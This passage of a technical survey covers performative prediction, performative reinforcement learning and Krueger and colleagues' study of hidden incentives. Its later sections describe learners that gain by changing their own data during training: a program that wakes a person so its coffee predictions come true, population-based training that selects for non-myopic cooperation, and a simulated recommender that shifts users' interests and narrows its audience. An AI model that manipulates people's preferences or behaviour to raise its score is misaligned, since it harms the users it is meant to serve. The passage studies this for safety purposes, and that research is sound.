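| Pick up corn from clutter | 40% | 45% | 100% | 20 min |
| Stack two cubes | 40% | 35% | 100% | 30 min |
| Clean a whiteboard | 45% | 50% | 100% | 40 min |
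| Average | 45.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | |

The arm also became faster. The average attempt took 115 steps (about 12 seconds) before the online stage and 39 steps (about 4 seconds) after it. The reward included a small penalty for each step, so online training favored shorter attempts, whereas a cloned policy copies the pace of the demonstrations.

These improvements are large, but the success rates are all multiples of five percentage points, as they would be with 20 attempts per task. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. On the physical arm, the method was compared only with behaviour cloning, so we can't tell which part of it made the difference.

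On six simulated tasks, the method averaged 82% with one starting model and 87% with another, compared with 71% for the best competing method and 45% for Cal-QL. Without the warm-up, performance dropped as soon as online training began, and the learner needed 28,000 steps instead of 18,000 to reach 80% success at stacking cubes, and 8,000 instead of 4,000 at pushing a cube.

### The assumption behind the tests

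The arm's cups and drawers behave the same way however often it practises. The other experiments also rely on an environment that training does not change. Li and colleagues state this assumption directly: "the underlying MDP remains identical across both phases". The transition function $T$ and reward function $r$ of the Markov decision process (MDP) stay fixed, and fine-tuning changes only which states the learner visits and which actions it takes. A logged transition therefore remains accurate, so RLPD can reuse old data indefinitely, and a critic's early errors are errors in estimating a fixed set of values.

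An environment can change between offline learning and fine-tuning without responding to the learner. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, trained simulated legged robots on logs from undamaged robots, then fine-tuned them with joint faults computed in advance against the offline policy. They removed the penalty for deviating from the logged actions during fine-tuning, because those actions might no longer work on a faulty robot. In one version, a schedule changed how often faults occurred based on the robot's performance, but the experimenters wrote that schedule, and nothing in the robot's surroundings adapted to its behaviour.

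On the news page, the pessimistic policy learned from the logs would show an alarming story on every visit. The critic predicts a click rate of 30%, but readers who see only alarming stories click 12% of the time. A warm-up with the frozen policy would measure the 12% accurately, and fine-tuning would correct the critic to match, even though the 30% was also accurate for the readers in the log. If the policy then moved back to calm stories, readers would regain interest in alarming ones, and the 12% would be out of date too. Benchmarks that use the same fixed simulator for the logs and for fine-tuning can't reveal this problem, because the simulator doesn't change in response to the deployed policy.

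## When people and markets respond to the deployed policy

To choose a policy, the news page's owner needs to know how readers would click after reacting to that policy. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a theory of this problem in *Performative Prediction*, which shares its main title with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's later overview. In one of the 2020 paper's examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

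### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data distribution of standard supervised learning with a map. $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results when someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. In causal terms, it is the distribution under an intervention that sets the model to $\theta$. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

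$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

The parameters appear twice because the model affects both the data and the loss on each record. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model $\theta_S$ is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it brings about itself:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

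Anyone who deploys a stable model, waits for people to respond and retrains will get the same model back. Another model might still have a lower loss after people had responded to it, but data collected under the stable model can't show this.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same model can describe two equally large groups of borrowers, if borrowers with a higher predicted repayment rate get better terms, which make them more likely to repay. The predicted repayment rate is $\frac{1}{2} + \theta$ for the stronger group and $\frac{1}{2} - \theta$ for the weaker one. The true rates are $\frac{1}{2} \pm (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)$, where $\varepsilon$ is how strongly repayment responds to the prediction. For squared error, the stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and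 the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, the stable model predicts that 75% of the stronger group will repay, and 75% do. The optimal model predicts 83.3%, but 76.7% repay. Its forecasts are off by nearly seven percentage points, yet its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188). Its exaggerated forecasts push the two groups' repayment rates further apart, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict.

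### When retraining settles

The usual reaction to shifting data is to retrain on the newest records, deploy the result and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this procedure converges when the response is weak compared with the curvature of the loss. Three numbers enter the condition:

- $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
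- $\beta$, the smoothness, limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change.
- $\gamma$, the strong convexity, is the least curvature the loss has in any direction.

Each round of retraining then satisfies

$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta_S \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\, \lVert \theta_t - \theta_S \rVert.$$

If the deployed model is a distance $\Delta$ from the stable one, its data differ from the stable model's data by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$. The gradient of the average loss therefore differs by at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta$. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, that difference can move the minimum by at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta/\gamma$. When $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, the distance shrinks every round and retraining converges to a single stable model.

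Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does not hold. An abrupt response may leave no stable model. Suppose an event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below one half. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

Neural networks don't meet the curvature condition because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore models the data as depending on the network's predictions instead of its parameters, and defines stability in terms of predictions too. This also fits cases where people see only a model's outputs.

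In a simulation based on 18,357 credit records, Perdomo and colleagues let applicants adjust three of ten features, including their number of open credit lines, to look less risky without becoming more likely to repay. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to the model, but did not converge when they responded strongly. Taking a single gradient step each round also converged for weak responses, although none of the settings met the condition in the theorem for that method. The theoretical conditions for convergence are therefore sufficient but can be much stricter than necessary.

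### The news page solved

If $a$ is the share of alarming stories, the number of clicks per visit is

$$a\,(0.32 - 0.2a) + 0.2\,(1-a) = 0.2 + 0.12a - 0.2a^2.$$

The policy with 90% alarm would earn 0.146, not the 0.29 that importance weighting estimated. The best alarm share is 0.3, where the derivative $0.12 - 0.4a$ is zero and the policy earns 0.218.

Without this formula, the owner can still retrain on fresh clicks each time readers have adjusted. When readers are used to a share $a$, a new policy with share $b$ appears to earn

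$$0.2 + b\,(0.12 - 0.2a).$$

This is a straight line in $b$, so the best-looking share is 1 if $a$ is below 0.6 and 0 if it is above. Starting from the logged share of 0.1, retraining sets the share of alarming stories to 1. Readers tire of them, so the next round sets the share to 0. Rested readers would click on 32% of alarming stories, so the round after that sets it back to 1. Clicks per visit alternate between 0.12 and 0.20 and never return to the initial 0.21. The theorem doesn't apply because a straight line has no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar linear loss to show that retraining can alternate like this however weak the response is.

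The owner could instead move the share a little in whichever direction the latest clicks favour:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \eta\,(0.12 - 0.2a_t).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 1, the share goes from 0.10 to 0.20, 0.28 and 0.34, and settles at 0.6, where both kinds of story have the same click rate. Clicks per visit first rise to almost 0.218, then fall to 0.200, which is below the level in the log.

The owner can't predict this fall from the fresh data. When 40% of stories are alarming, readers click on 24% of them and on 20% of calm ones, so one more alarming story seems to add clicks. But it also makes readers slightly less likely to click on all the others. The true slope is $0.12 - 0.4a$, and the owner's version leaves out the $-0.2a$ that accounts for this effect. Bottou and colleagues added the same kind of term for advertisers' bids at Bing.

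Subtracting a penalty of $0.2b^2$ in each retraining gives the objective curvature. The share that looks best becomes $b = 0.3 - 0.5a$, so the share moves from 0.1 to 0.25, 0.175 and 0.2125, and each round halves its distance from 0.2. The theorem gives the same rate, $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma = 0.5$, because $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.4$.

| Procedure | Share of alarming stories | Clicks per visit |
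|---|---|---|
| Logged policy | 0.1 | 0.210 |
| Full retraining | 1 and 0 in turn | 0.120 and 0.200 |
| Small gradient steps | 0.6 | 0.200 |
| Full retraining with penalty | 0.2 | 0.216 |
| Best policy | 0.3 | 0.218 |

The penalised version comes close to the best policy partly by luck. Doubling the penalty would lower the share to 0.12 and the clicks to 0.212. Halving it would put the stable point at 0.3, but full retraining would then alternate between 0.1 and 0.5 instead of settling there. An owner who knew the slope of the readers' response could choose the right penalty, but could also calculate the best share directly. Retraining on fresh data, however often, doesn't by itself lead to the best policy.

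### Stable models that are far from optimal

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within a distance of $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For the penalised news page, this bound is 1, which is wide enough to include every possible share. If the penalty counts as part of the loss, the actual gap is only 0.05, but the owner can't learn this from the bound.

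Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining finds the worst model available. In a simple version, the model is a number $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, every data point equals $\varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is $-\theta z + \theta^2/2$. Retraining multiplies $\theta$ by $\varepsilon$ each round, so it converges to 0 whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1. The performative risk is

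$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon\right)\theta^2.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.75$, this equals $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at 0. The convergence theorem holds, and it guarantees convergence to 0, the worst model. The best models are $-1$ and $1$, which move the data furthest.

Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex if $\varepsilon$ is at most $\gamma/(2\beta)$, half the strength that retraining can tolerate, and the data respond to a blend of two models in a suitably regular way. A search that keeps going downhill on the performative risk itself will then reach the optimum. Above that strength, the risk may not be convex, though for some simple responses it can be convex at any strength. In one of their examples, an election forecast that predicts a wide margin lowers turnout, and so shifts the result by an amount proportional to the model's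 parameters.

They also propose estimating the response and then choosing the best model for the estimated response. On the news page, the owner could run alarming stories at shares of 0.1 and 0.5, wait for readers to adjust each time, and record click rates of 30% and 22%. The line through those two points gives a best share of 0.3. With 10,000 visits at each setting, sampling error would typically shift the answer by about two percentage points. If the true response were curved, fitting a straight line would add a further error that more visits at the same two settings couldn't correct.

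### Learning the response from past predictions

A lender can't easily give people different credit scores just to see what happens. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when ordinary records already contain the answer. Their target is

$$M(x,\hat y) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid X = x,\, do(\hat Y = \hat y)\right],$$

the average outcome for people with features $x$ if the model gave them the prediction $\hat y$. The method trains a second model on past records to predict the outcome from a person's features and the prediction that person received.

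This usually can't work, because the features determine the prediction. Suppose the deployed model always predicts $\hat y = 2x$, and the average outcome is $0.3x + 0.1\hat y$. The records fit $0.5x$ equally well, which would mean predictions have no effect. They also fit $0.25\hat y$, which would mean the average outcome depends only on the prediction. More records wouldn't help, because people with the same features always get the same prediction. This is the coverage problem again, with the prediction as the action.

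Ignoring the response is also risky. Suppose an outcome changes by $\alpha$ for each unit of the prediction. A model trained without recorded predictions then has an extra loss under a new deployment that grows with $\alpha^2$ times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. Doubling the differences between the old and new predictions roughly quadruples the extra loss.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which past records are enough:

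- If the predictions contained random noise, similar people received different predictions, and the records reveal the effect of any prediction that had some chance of occurring.
- If the deployed model was more complex than the direct effect of the features, the mismatch separates the two. With $\hat y = x^2 + x$ and a direct effect known to be a straight line, any curvature in the outcomes must come from the predictions.
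- If the predictions took only a few values, such as "approve" and "reject", people just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, and a jump in their outcomes shows the effect.

The second and third also assume that the effects of the features and the prediction add up without interacting. An engineer has to justify that assumption from outside the data.

The test used Census income data with a simulated response. Including the original model's predictions made forecasts under a new model worse when the original model was linear and deterministic. When its predictions were complex, rounded or even slightly noisy, including them worked as well as training on data from the new deployment.

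The analysis assumes that predictions change outcomes but not people's features, so it doesn't cover applicants who change their shoes or close a credit line in response. It also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. Random noise, the most dependable of the three situations, would mean assigning borrowers random interest rates, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say they don't expect under current lending rules.

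Randomising individual stories on the news page wouldn't show how readers react to the overall mix, so the owner would have to vary the share itself. Giving different readers different shares at the same time would work if each reader tires only of what they personally see. If readers also hear about the stories from friends, the groups would affect each other, which would bias the comparison.

### When transitions and rewards depend on the policy

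The news page has one step per visit, but in a task with many steps, people's reactions can change both the state that follows each action and the reward for it. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) model this in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* as a Markov decision process whose transitions $P_\pi$ and rewards $r_\pi$ depend on the deployed policy $\pi$. Their examples include a self-driving car that changes how pedestrians and other drivers behave. The expected reward of policy $\pi$ in the environment that $\pi'$ brings about is $V^{\pi}_{\pi'}$. An optimal policy has the highest $V^{\pi}_{\pi}$, while a stable policy $\pi_S$ is the best policy for the environment it creates, so it maximises $V^{\pi}_{\pi_S}$ over $\pi$.

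The stable policy and the best policy can differ even with a single state. Suppose a policy takes action A with probability $p$ and action B otherwise, and the rewards are $\frac{1}{2} - \varepsilon p$ for A and $\frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon p$ for B. B is better whenever $p$ is above zero, so the only stable policy always takes B and earns 0.5 per step. But taking A more often raises the reward for B, so the best policy takes A a quarter of the time and earns $0.5 + \varepsilon/8$ per step.

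Repeated retraining is harder to analyse here because a change in transitions also changes which state-visit distributions are possible. Mandal and colleagues have the learner choose $d(s,a)$, the discounted number of times it will take each action in each state. In every round, it maximises

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_t(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)^2$$

among the choices that are possible in the current environment. The penalty favours spreading visits out, and supplies the curvature that the plain objective lacks. If transitions and rewards change by at most $\varepsilon_P$ and $\varepsilon_r$ per unit change in $d$, retraining converges to a policy that is stable for the penalised objective whenever

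$$\lambda > \frac{12\,|S|^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5|S|\varepsilon_P)}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor.

This condition requires a very large penalty. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, $\lambda$ must exceed about two million. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10, so the learner would practically ignore it and spread its visits as evenly as possible. The theorem shows that retraining always converges with a large enough penalty, but it doesn't help an engineer choose how large to make it.

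The experiments needed a far smaller penalty weight. In a grid world, one agent steered an object towards a goal while a second party, which adapted to each new policy, could override the agent's moves by giving up some reward. With a penalty weight of 1, retraining converged when the second party responded smoothly but not when its response was close to all-or-nothing. When the response was smooth and the penalty weight varied, retraining converged only if the weight was large enough.

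When the learner has only samples, each round becomes an offline reinforcement learning problem, with data logged by the currently deployed policy. Mandal and colleagues therefore also require coverage, meaning that the deployed policy must visit the states and actions that the next policy will use, in an environment that has already reacted to the deployed policy. In the grid world, more recorded runs per round brought the learner closer to the stable policy.

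### People who adjust slowly

Mandal and colleagues assume that the environment responds fully before the next round, but people often take longer. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets each round's environment depend on both the deployed policy and the previous environment, and compares three retraining schedules. The first retrains every round. The second keeps a policy in place for $k$ rounds and retrains on data from the last one. The third also waits $k$ rounds but uses data from all of them, with more from the recent ones.

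Suppose that each night, readers of the penalised news page move 15% of the way from the share of alarm they are used to towards the share they now see. Retraining every night for ten nights reduces their distance from the stable point to about 8% of what it was. Retraining once and then waiting ten nights reduces it to about 20%. Rank and colleagues find the same trade-off in their theory, where waiting needs fewer retrainings but may take more rounds in total.

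The third schedule uses the data that the second discards. With $k = 3$ and each round supplying 1.1 times as many samples as the one before, the three rounds contribute 30%, 33% and 37% of the data. Data from the early rounds are slightly out of date, but when people change slowly, the benefit of having more data outweighs the error this introduces. In a grid world like the earlier one, with a second agent that adapted gradually, this schedule settled fastest over 20 trials at each speed of response tested in the main comparison. The main measure was the distance of each policy from the average of that run's last ten policies, which indicates how soon learning settled but gives little information about how good the final policy was.

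### Searching for the optimal policy

All three schedules aim at stable policies. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim at the optimum by measuring the slope that retraining misses. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Choose a random small change to the current policy.
2. Deploy the policy with the change added, then with it subtracted, and estimate the total reward of each in the environment it brings about.
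3. Repeat with other random changes, and average the results to estimate which direction raises the reward fastest.
4. Move part of the way towards the policy that this direction favours, while keeping a minimum probability for every action.

On the news page, small gradient steps on fresh clicks stop at a share of 0.6 because both kinds of story look equally good there. Testing shares of 0.55 and 0.65 would give 0.2055 and 0.1935 clicks per visit, a slope of $-0.12$, so the owner would reduce the share. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 17,000 visits at each setting, which is more than the whole original log. It would take even more visits as the share approached 0.3 and the slope flattened.

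Chen and Huang prove that the method finds a policy whose reward is within any chosen distance of the optimum. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as many. Each evaluation takes only computing time in a simulation, but with real users it requires deploying another policy and waiting until they have adjusted to it.

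The proof requires transitions and rewards to change smoothly with the policy, and every policy to visit every state reasonably often. It also requires adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, and this bonus must be large compared with the environment's response to the policy. The guaranteed optimum maximizes reward plus bonus, so it may not maximize reward alone. In a simulated comparison, the method did better than repeated retraining on both measures.

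### Responses that nobody has measured

Whether retraining settles and how far from the optimum it ends up depend on how strongly people and markets respond. Few organisations know the strength of this response, and the news page's owner can't get it from the log. A few rounds of retraining show whether the model seems to be settling, but a settled model may still perform worse than any other, as in Miller and colleagues' example.

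The theory also covers only some kinds of response. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) contrasts performative prediction, which assumes that data shift smoothly with the model, with approaches that model what people want and how hard it is for them to change. Assuming smoothness means an engineer doesn't have to guess people's motives, but some responses are abrupt. A lender that starts approving applicants who wear Oxfords may see no change for weeks, then see every applicant wearing them once the rule becomes known.

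Another assumption is that the same policy always eventually leads to the same data. Rank and colleagues allow for delay, but their environment still converges to a state that doesn't depend on where it started. The assumption would fail if, for example, readers who cancelled their subscriptions over a month of alarming stories didn't return once the stories were calm again.

In every experiment described above, the researchers specified the response to the policy, and the grid-world partners reacted according to a smooth formula of the kind the theorems assume. These tests are good evidence that the algorithms work as intended when the assumptions hold, but they can't show how often real readers, borrowers or drivers satisfy those assumptions.

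### Profitable changes to people

Even when the response to a policy is known perfectly, the optimal policy may be undesirable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the goal of predicting accurately from the goal of steering the outcome. A doctor who predicts an illness early hopes to prevent it, which would make the prediction false. Performative risk measures only what its loss function measures, so if the loss is prediction error, the optimal model may steer people towards being predictable, as the exaggerating lender does with its two groups of borrowers.

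On the news page, the optimum looks harmless because readers tire of alarm, so showing less of it gets more clicks. Suppose instead that readers acquired a taste for alarm, and their click rate on alarming stories was $0.15 + 0.2a$. At the logged share of $a = 0.1$, they would click on 17% of alarming stories and 20% of calm ones. Full retraining would drop the alarming stories and settle at 0.20 clicks per visit. An owner who first estimated the response, as Miller and colleagues suggest, would find that showing only alarming stories gets 0.35 clicks per visit.

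Both policies are stable, but only the second is optimal. Each round of retraining optimizes for readers' current taste and ignores any gain from changing it, while a search for the optimum counts that gain in full. The click rate doesn't measure whether readers are better off with the new taste, so an owner who wants to rule out policies that raise clicks by changing taste needs an objective that forbids some kinds of influence.

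## When a learner gains from changing its own data during training

The search for a performatively optimal policy deliberately counts any gain the policy makes by changing people. A learner can also benefit from such changes when its designers chose a training method meant to ignore them. A 2019 talk on the work of Krueger and colleagues described a program that predicts when a person wants coffee. The person has coffee every morning but sometimes tries to sleep in, and the program learns to wake them up.

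A performance measure such as prediction accuracy defines success for a learner but doesn't specify which ways of achieving it are acceptable. Krueger and colleagues argue that the choice of training algorithm partly fills this gap, because it affects which ways the learner discovers.

### Incentives a learner doesn't act on

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues an incentive if it actually shows the behaviour.

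A news recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict. If its training algorithm never connects a recommendation with who visits the next day, the incentive is present but hidden. A different algorithm might reveal the incentive, but the recommender might still not pursue it, perhaps because it can't learn which stories make people leave. Engineers already hide incentives on purpose. For example, they keep the test set away from a model because it would score higher if it trained on it.

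Myopic training, in which a learner maximises only its immediate reward or accuracy, normally hides from the learner the incentive to shift its data. A prediction or action can only change data that arrive later, and a myopic learner gets no credit for what happens later. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to change people's tastes over rewarding a system for keeping tastes as they are, since tastes also change for good reasons, such as hearing a convincing argument.

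It is hard to tell from behaviour whether an incentive is hidden, because a learner that leaves its users alone may just lack the capacity or training to influence them. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", named after the small checks that programmers run on individual pieces of code. The tests are so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that its training reveals.

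### A worse guess that pays off later

In the supervised test, the learner has no inputs and predicts two numbers at each step. The second number, $y_2$, always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first, $y_1$, also has mean 0, but its variance depends on a hidden state $s$:

$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s\,\sigma^2), \qquad s_{t+1} = 0 \text{ if } \hat y_2 > 0.5, \text{ and } 1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

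The loss is the squared error, so the best guess for both numbers at any step is 0. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for $y_2$, $y_1$ is 0 at the next step and trivial to predict.

Suppose $\sigma^2 = 1$. A learner that always guesses 0 for both numbers has an expected squared error of 1 on each, or 2 in total. A learner that always guesses slightly more than 0.5 for $y_2$ has an error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the other, so its total is lower in the long run, although each guess adds about 0.25 to its current error. This strategy lowers the long-run total whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25.

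Ordinary gradient descent passes the test. Each update compares the current guess with the current number, so it pulls $\hat y_2$ towards 0 regardless of the next step.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of population-based training, a common way to tune learners. It trains many learners in parallel and, after a fixed number of steps (the interval), replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also makes small random changes to their settings, here the learning rate. Each learner's score was its loss on the last step of the interval. Because the method copies weights as well as settings, it can directly spread a behaviour that happened to score well. With large populations and short intervals, many learners ended up guessing more than 0.5 for $y_2$.

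The online essay *Non-myopia stories* explains this result by saying that gradient descent reinforces only what raises performance within an episode, while an outer loop can select for properties that help in later episodes.

### A game against one's past self

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous action. It can't observe that action, and its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. The reward at each step is

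$$r_t = \mathbf{1}[a_{t-1} = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_t = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This gives four possible rewards.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Whatever the learner did before, defecting raises its reward by half a point now and lowers it by a full point at the next step. A learner that always defects gets −½ per step in the long run, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation counts as failure in this test, although it is usually the good outcome in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The designers asked for a learner that maximises its immediate reward, and cooperating means giving up reward now for a better situation later.

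The learner used REINFORCE, the algorithm from the YouTube recommender, with a discount factor of 0, so later rewards had no weight. Learners almost never failed without an outer loop, but they often did with population-based training, especially when the population was large and the interval between selections was short. A large population is more likely to contain a few learners that cooperate by chance, and frequent selection gives the outer loop more opportunities to copy them.

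Krueger and colleagues also varied how cooperating affects the learner's immediate reward. If cooperating doesn't reduce that reward, or increases it, a learner may cooperate by chance or because cooperating is the myopic choice. These versions served as baselines for distinguishing a real bias towards the future from randomness.

### How selection undoes myopia

One explanation is that the outer loop optimises reward over more steps than the learner does. If selection depends on the total reward over ten steps, a cooperator's total includes the benefits of its earlier cooperation. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the summed reward over the interval. Learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

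Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when the interval was one step and no score covered more than one reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method picks up a correlation between a learner's current policy and its current state. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step too, so it is probably in the state with higher rewards.

The paper describes the beginning of an example with five learners and no inner training, in which all five cooperate until one starts to defect. After each step, a copy of the highest-scoring learner replaces the lowest-scoring one. Applying the same rules for a few more steps shows what happens to the defectors.

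| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copy made after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | 2 replaces 1 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 |

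Defection spreads at first because the first defection after a run of cooperation earns a reward of ½. Once both defectors are affected by their own past defections, they score below the cooperators, and selection removes them. In real training, the myopic inner loop keeps pushing learners back towards defection, so the outcome depends on whether selection or the inner loop is stronger.

The same thing could happen with people who read the news page. In the version where readers acquire a taste for alarm, they click on alarming stories at a rate of $0.15 + 0.2a$, where $a$ is the share of alarming stories they are used to. An owner who retrains each time readers have adjusted will drop alarming stories if $a$ starts below 0.25 and run only alarming stories if it starts above. Suppose the owner retrains 20 local editions this way, each with its own readers. Nineteen start at $a = 0.1$ and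 settle at a 20% click rate, while one happens to start at 0.4 and settles at 35%. If the owner copies the best edition's policy to the worst ones and waits for readers to adjust, those editions will stay with alarming stories too. The owner has then chosen between policies by their results on readers the policies had already changed, even though no learner looked ahead.

### Q-learning without an outer loop

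The correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning on the same game with a discount factor of 0. For each action, the learner stored the average of all rewards it had received when taking that action. It took the action with the higher average 90% of the time and picked at random otherwise.

If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the learner would correctly defect. But when a learner mostly cooperates, its previous action was usually cooperation, so its rewards for cooperating are mostly 0 instead of an even mix of 0 and −1. When it switches to defecting, it gets ½ once and then a series of −½s, which lower its estimate of defecting's value until it switches back.

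In three of five runs, the learner went on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Over 30 runs, including those five, it failed in ten, and in those ten the values for defecting and cooperating both stayed close to −0.07. Lengthening the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps did not eliminate persistent failures. In the runs that passed, the values were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. The value for defecting matches what a learner that defects on 95% of steps should get, $0.95 \times (-0.5) + 0.05 \times 0.5 = -0.45$.

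These failures occurred only when Krueger and colleagues gave the learner one invented memory of a defection that earned −½ and set the first state as though it had just cooperated. Without these conditions, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't show that ordinary Q-learning often fails in this way.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory of a closely related situation, in which learners estimate the value of each action, as Q-learning does, and the reward depends directly on the policy. Such environments are named after Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle in which someone predicts your choice and fills a box based on that prediction before you choose.

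The theory's central question is whether a policy is ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is a best action given that the learner has this policy. This is much like performative stability. In the game above, consider a policy that has long cooperated with probability $p$. Its expected reward is $p - \frac{1}{2}$ on steps where it defects and $p - 1$ on steps where it cooperates. Defecting is better by $\frac{1}{2}$ for every $p$, so always defecting is the only ratifiable policy, although always cooperating earns more.

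According to the summary of the theory in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), value-based learners can't converge to a policy that isn't ratifiable, and they may fail to reach the best policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some cases a learner normally can't converge to it and so never settles. This fits the failed Q-learning runs, where the learner kept switching between two nearly equal values. An engineer therefore can't infer how a learner will behave during training from the policy it ought to settle on. In response, the 2026 paper proposes a learner that plans for the worst case over a set of possible environments, but so far implements it only for simple choice problems in which the state doesn't change.

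A more sophisticated learner might fail in another way. *Open Problems with Myopia*, another online essay, describes a button that, when pressed, imposes a penalty of 10 on every agent after time step 1,000. An agent that cares only about its own reward but doesn't know which step it is on will leave the button alone if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is one of those later agents. Its behaviour then benefits later agents even though its motive is myopic. The unit tests didn't involve learners that could reason like this.

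### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a small model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the following happens:

1. A user arrives, and the more loyal types of user arrive more often.
2. The recommender sees the user's type and chooses an article for the top position.
3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests.
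4. Users of that type become more loyal in proportion to their interest in the top article.
5. Their interest in the top article's topic rises, while their interest in the other topics falls slightly to compensate.

Changes in loyalty alter who visits the site, and changes in interests alter what a given user clicks. The last step reflects psychological research on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim more if they have seen it before. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks by ordinary supervised learning. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 learners at a time, each with its own copy of the site, and ran 20 trials with and without population-based training. Every ten steps, the outer loop selected learners by accuracy.

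Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and increased the overall change in interests. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually narrowed to a single type of user.

These changes would have happened to some extent with any recommender, because the researchers built them into the site. More accurate recommenders might also change users more just because they are more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues compared learners at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and less below it. They conclude that only fairly strong learners exploit the opportunity that the outer loop gives them.

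That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison can't separate cause from effect, because accuracy also rises when an audience becomes more uniform. The results held as long as the types of user were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests (at rates of 0.03 and 0.003 in the main experiment). The simulation shows that selecting recommenders by accuracy can speed up changes in an audience, but nothing in it was measured on real readers.

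### Moving learners between environments

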